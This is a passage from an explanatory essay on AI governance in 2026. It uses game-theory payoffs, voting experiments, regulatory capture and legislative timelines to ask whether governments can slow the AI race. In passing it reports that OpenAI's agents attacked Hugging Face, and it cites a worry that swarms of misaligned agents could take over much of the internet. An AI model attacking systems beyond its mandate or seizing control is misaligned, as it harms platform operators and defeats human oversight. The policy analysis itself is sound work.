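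Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

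None of those subjects is itself a limit on the speed of development. Disclosure and independent checks could still provide some of the assurance that a stag hunt requires. In a prisoner's dilemma, the compact would also need consequences for countries that broke it or stayed outside. Like the Montreal Protocol, it could be written to take effect only once enough countries had ratified it. If those had to include both the United States and China, neither would be bound before the other.

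## Whether governments will intervene, and in time

Intervention by treaty or law requires governments or legislatures that want to act. Models that include a fine usually assume that an authority willing to impose it already exists. In practice, somebody has to campaign for the rule, write it and staff the agency that enforces it, and everyone who benefits would rather leave this work to others.

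### Who pays for the rule

Suppose five companies are racing and get 2 each, as in the running matrix. A law would raise each company's payoff to 3, a total gain of 5, but getting it passed takes a campaign that costs 1.5. No company will pay for the campaign alone, because its own gain is only 1. Two could split the cost and each come out 0.25 ahead, but each would do better if the others paid. Social scientists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*. The law that would resolve the companies' original dilemma is itself a public good, so they face another dilemma over who will pay for it.

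Governments can pay for rules out of taxes, but only if officials want to, and officials hear most from those with the most at stake. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups whose members each have a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to gain. Suppose that each year a rule saves 100 million households $10 each and costs one company $500 million. The public gains twice what the company loses, yet no household would spend more than $10 a year supporting the rule, while the company might spend hundreds of millions fighting it. A household has far more than $10 at stake in a catastrophe, but its letter to a senator is still very unlikely to determine whether a rule passes.

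The problem eases if one player expects to gain enough to pay for the campaign on its own. Amodei wrote in mid-2026 that Anthropic would give "substantial financial backing" to its own legislative proposals. That may get a rule written, but it also gives a large role in writing it to a company the rule would govern.

### Voters who expect nobody to change

Politicians might resist the companies if voters demanded a good rule, but voters may not demand one. In an experiment reported in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018), participants voted on policies that would change the payoffs of a game. A majority rejected a policy that imposed a direct cost on everyone but would have freed them from a prisoner's dilemma by making cooperation dominant. Participants also tended to support policies that brought a direct benefit but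 created a dilemma. In both cases, they voted badly partly because they underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's behaviour.

In the running matrix, an expected fine of 2.5 makes both players hold back, and each gets 3 instead of 2. A player who mistakenly expects the rival to race regardless compares the 2 they get now with the 0 they would get by holding back alone, so the fine looks like a loss. A player will vote for the fine only if they think there is more than a two-thirds chance that it will make the rival hold back.

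The design of a policy can partly make up for this. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) gave participants a choice between an inefficient status quo and a reform. Only 27.5% voted for a tax. Support rose to 41.7% when the researchers added "priority incentives", and to 70% for a policy that relied on those incentives alone. Such incentives appeal to a voter who doubts that others will change, even though they should rarely apply once people change. A government could try something comparable with AI developers by promising 2.1 to any company that holds back while its rival races. Even a company that distrusted its rival would then prefer the law to a race worth 2. If the fine stopped companies from racing, the government would not have to pay.

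Most people who vote on AI rules are not AI developers and would not pay the fines, so the experiments may exaggerate the public's reluctance. In the midterm elections of November 2026, candidates for governor who campaigned on tougher rules for data centres won in states from Texas to Ohio, according to Parekh. The mistake is more likely to affect the argument about China. A voter who assumes that China will race whatever the United States does sees only the disadvantages of slowing down. But that voter could be right, because the policy in the experiments applied to every player, while an American law does not apply to China.

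### The political record of 2026

The employees' statement of July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures at one count. It requested help in developing "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but left open whether anyone should use them. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people asking for outside help held senior positions at the companies in the race. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Players in a stag hunt need common knowledge before they can cooperate with confidence. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the tools before the government got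 involved.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists the attack first among the causes of a shift in public opinion, ahead of a report on attempts to misuse Claude for bioweapons research. By mid-September, the heads of the leading labs were calling for a slower pace.

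The administration was unmoved. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress was in no hurry either. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he hosted the signing of the voluntary Accord. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

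Trump's tone changed more than his condition for accepting limits, which is that they not reduce the United States' lead. A player in the race with China would set the same condition. A bill that paired limits at home with tighter controls on chip exports might therefore have a better chance with him than limits alone.

The executives' own reputation may be hurting their cause. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October lawmakers and White House officials saw AI leaders as a political liability. Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Eleven weeks after his first call, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, as *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out.

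Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of the votes in each house. States can act without the federal government, and they kept passing AI laws after Trump signed an order meant to curtail them.

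### Is it regulatory capture?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Sacks says Amodei's plan is a clear case. He argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models. He also argues that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

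The objection is stronger if it doesn't depend on bad motives. Karpf, who favours regulation, thinks Amodei believes what he says. But Anthropic wants the government to require everyone to do the tests and audits that Anthropic already does, which would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. The evaluators could also come to favour the companies they inspect. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may be reluctant to offend a future employer. A sincere company, an honest evaluator and a grateful legislature could still produce a law that mainly protects the leading company.

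One test is to compare Amodei's proposals with what a company seeking only protection would want.

| Issue | What a company seeking protection would want | What Amodei supports |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | A federal law that overrides them | A federal minimum that states can exceed |
| Lawsuits | Immunity for companies that follow the rules | No immunity |
| Training | No power to stop its own runs | A power to stop anyone's, under a defined procedure |
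| Small companies | Rules that cover them too | Rules for companies at or near the frontier |
| Foreign rivals | Export controls | Export controls |

The measures in the first three rows count against the objection, because they would expose Anthropic to stricter states, to juries and to an agency that could halt its most valuable project. Amodei also fought a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes. The fourth row answers most of Sacks's point about small custom models, at least for now. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates warn that small models anyone can download and alter are also dangerous. If legislators extended the rules to those models, the fixed costs would fall where Sacks fears. Export controls serve Anthropic's interests and also address its stated fears, so its support for them is weak evidence of its motives.

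The proposed speed limit could set back Anthropic, its sponsor, a lot or almost not at all, depending on whether only the industry's leader has to wait. If only the leader has to wait, the delays in the earlier example would erase a three-month lead after two to five new models. The version Anthropic lobbies for would be better evidence of its motives than its essays are.

AI developers' record of voluntary restraint is mixed so far. Anthropic has delayed its next model and adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says could grow longer, according to The Straits Times. But Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's public listing, which went ahead in November. Altman did postpone OpenAI's listing, until the company could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so postponing the listing did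 not mean forgoing new money. Parekh notes that OpenAI's own plan for pacing includes no government role, waiting period or enforcement, so in its present form it would constrain the company little.

Legislators can write safeguards against capture into the law without settling the question of motives. The law could, for example, require that an agency choose and pay the evaluators, and it could bar those evaluators from working for the companies for some years afterwards.

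### When an accident helps and when it makes things worse

The second-order problem is easier to overcome after a disaster, when millions of people care about the same rule. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. A bill to strengthen drug regulation, stuck in Congress since 1933, became law in June 1938. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Two years later Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration, which is Amodei's model for regulating AI.

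The political scientist John Kingdon argued that such windows open when a recognised problem, a ready ​proposal and a favourable political mood come together. The OpenAI incident provided the problem and Anthropic already had a proposal, but the political mood was not favourable, at least in the White House. Amodei admits that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. According to Basu, Washington responded to the year's failures by formalising self-regulation.

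An accident can also make winning look more valuable. In the earlier game of building or pausing, where winning was worth 10 and a catastrophe was worth −90, a joint pause could hold only if the risk of losing control was above 10%. Suppose an accident raises both sides' estimate of that risk from 8% to 15%. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a joint pause can hold. But if the same accident shows how powerful the technology is and doubles the value of winning to 20, the threshold rises to about 18%. The estimated risk is still below it, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

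On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. An official could conclude from this that such models need restraint, or that the United States must have them before China does.

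The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to both cooperation and an arms build-up. Within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The Soviet Union, which had backed down from a position of weakness, also built far more long-range missiles in the years that followed. An AI accident is more likely to lead to rules if it happens at home and the victims are easy to identify. If a rival state's AI caused the harm, the public might demand a faster AI programme instead.

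### What eighteen months costs

Some laws take effect much faster than others. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties on general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025. Suppose a federal bill takes 18 months to pass, starting in January 2027, and the new agency needs another six months to begin enforcing it. The table shows how many new frontier models a single developer would release in those two years at two assumed speeds.

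| Date | Stage of the law | Models released, one every four months | One every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Introduction | 0 | 0 |
| July 2027 | Committee hearings | 1 | 3 |
| January 2028 | Votes and negotiation | 3 | 6 |
| July 2028 | Signature | 4 | 9 |
| January 2029 | Enforcement begins | 6 | 12 |

In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet. If so, the danger would arrive 10 to 16 months before the president signed this law. Amodei also thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk, and the legislative process alone would take about that long.

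Delay can also make the race harder to stop. The leading companies have sought trillion-dollar valuations, and Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. A slowdown would then hurt many people outside the industry, including voters with pension funds. Suppose that every three months new debts and data centres lower S by 0.25, while investors' expectations and fear of foreign rivals raise T by 0.25. R stays at 3 and P at 2.

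| | January 2027 | July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 5.5 |
| S | 0 | −1.5 |
| Expected fine that ends the race | Above 2 | Above 3.5 |
| Expected fine needed afterwards | Above 1 | Above 2.5 |
| Discount factor needed without a fine | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A bill that set the expected fine at 2.5 would be strong enough when it was introduced but too weak six months later. By the time it passed, even preserving restraint would require a larger fine than ending the race would have required at the start. The rates are invented, but acting early is always better when payoffs move in this direction.

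Waiting also lets legislators learn more about the dangers. Amodei cites the *Collingridge dilemma*, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. If AI becomes visibly more dangerous, companies may also come to prefer a joint slowdown, and a smaller intervention would then be enough.

Governments have some faster options. Karpf reports that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively. Congress could also pass a standby law, which would create an agency now but activate its power to block training only when models reached set levels of capability. This would give the employees the kind of option they asked for. But the law would give the agency a lot of discretion, which the companies would try to influence, and the bill would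 need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
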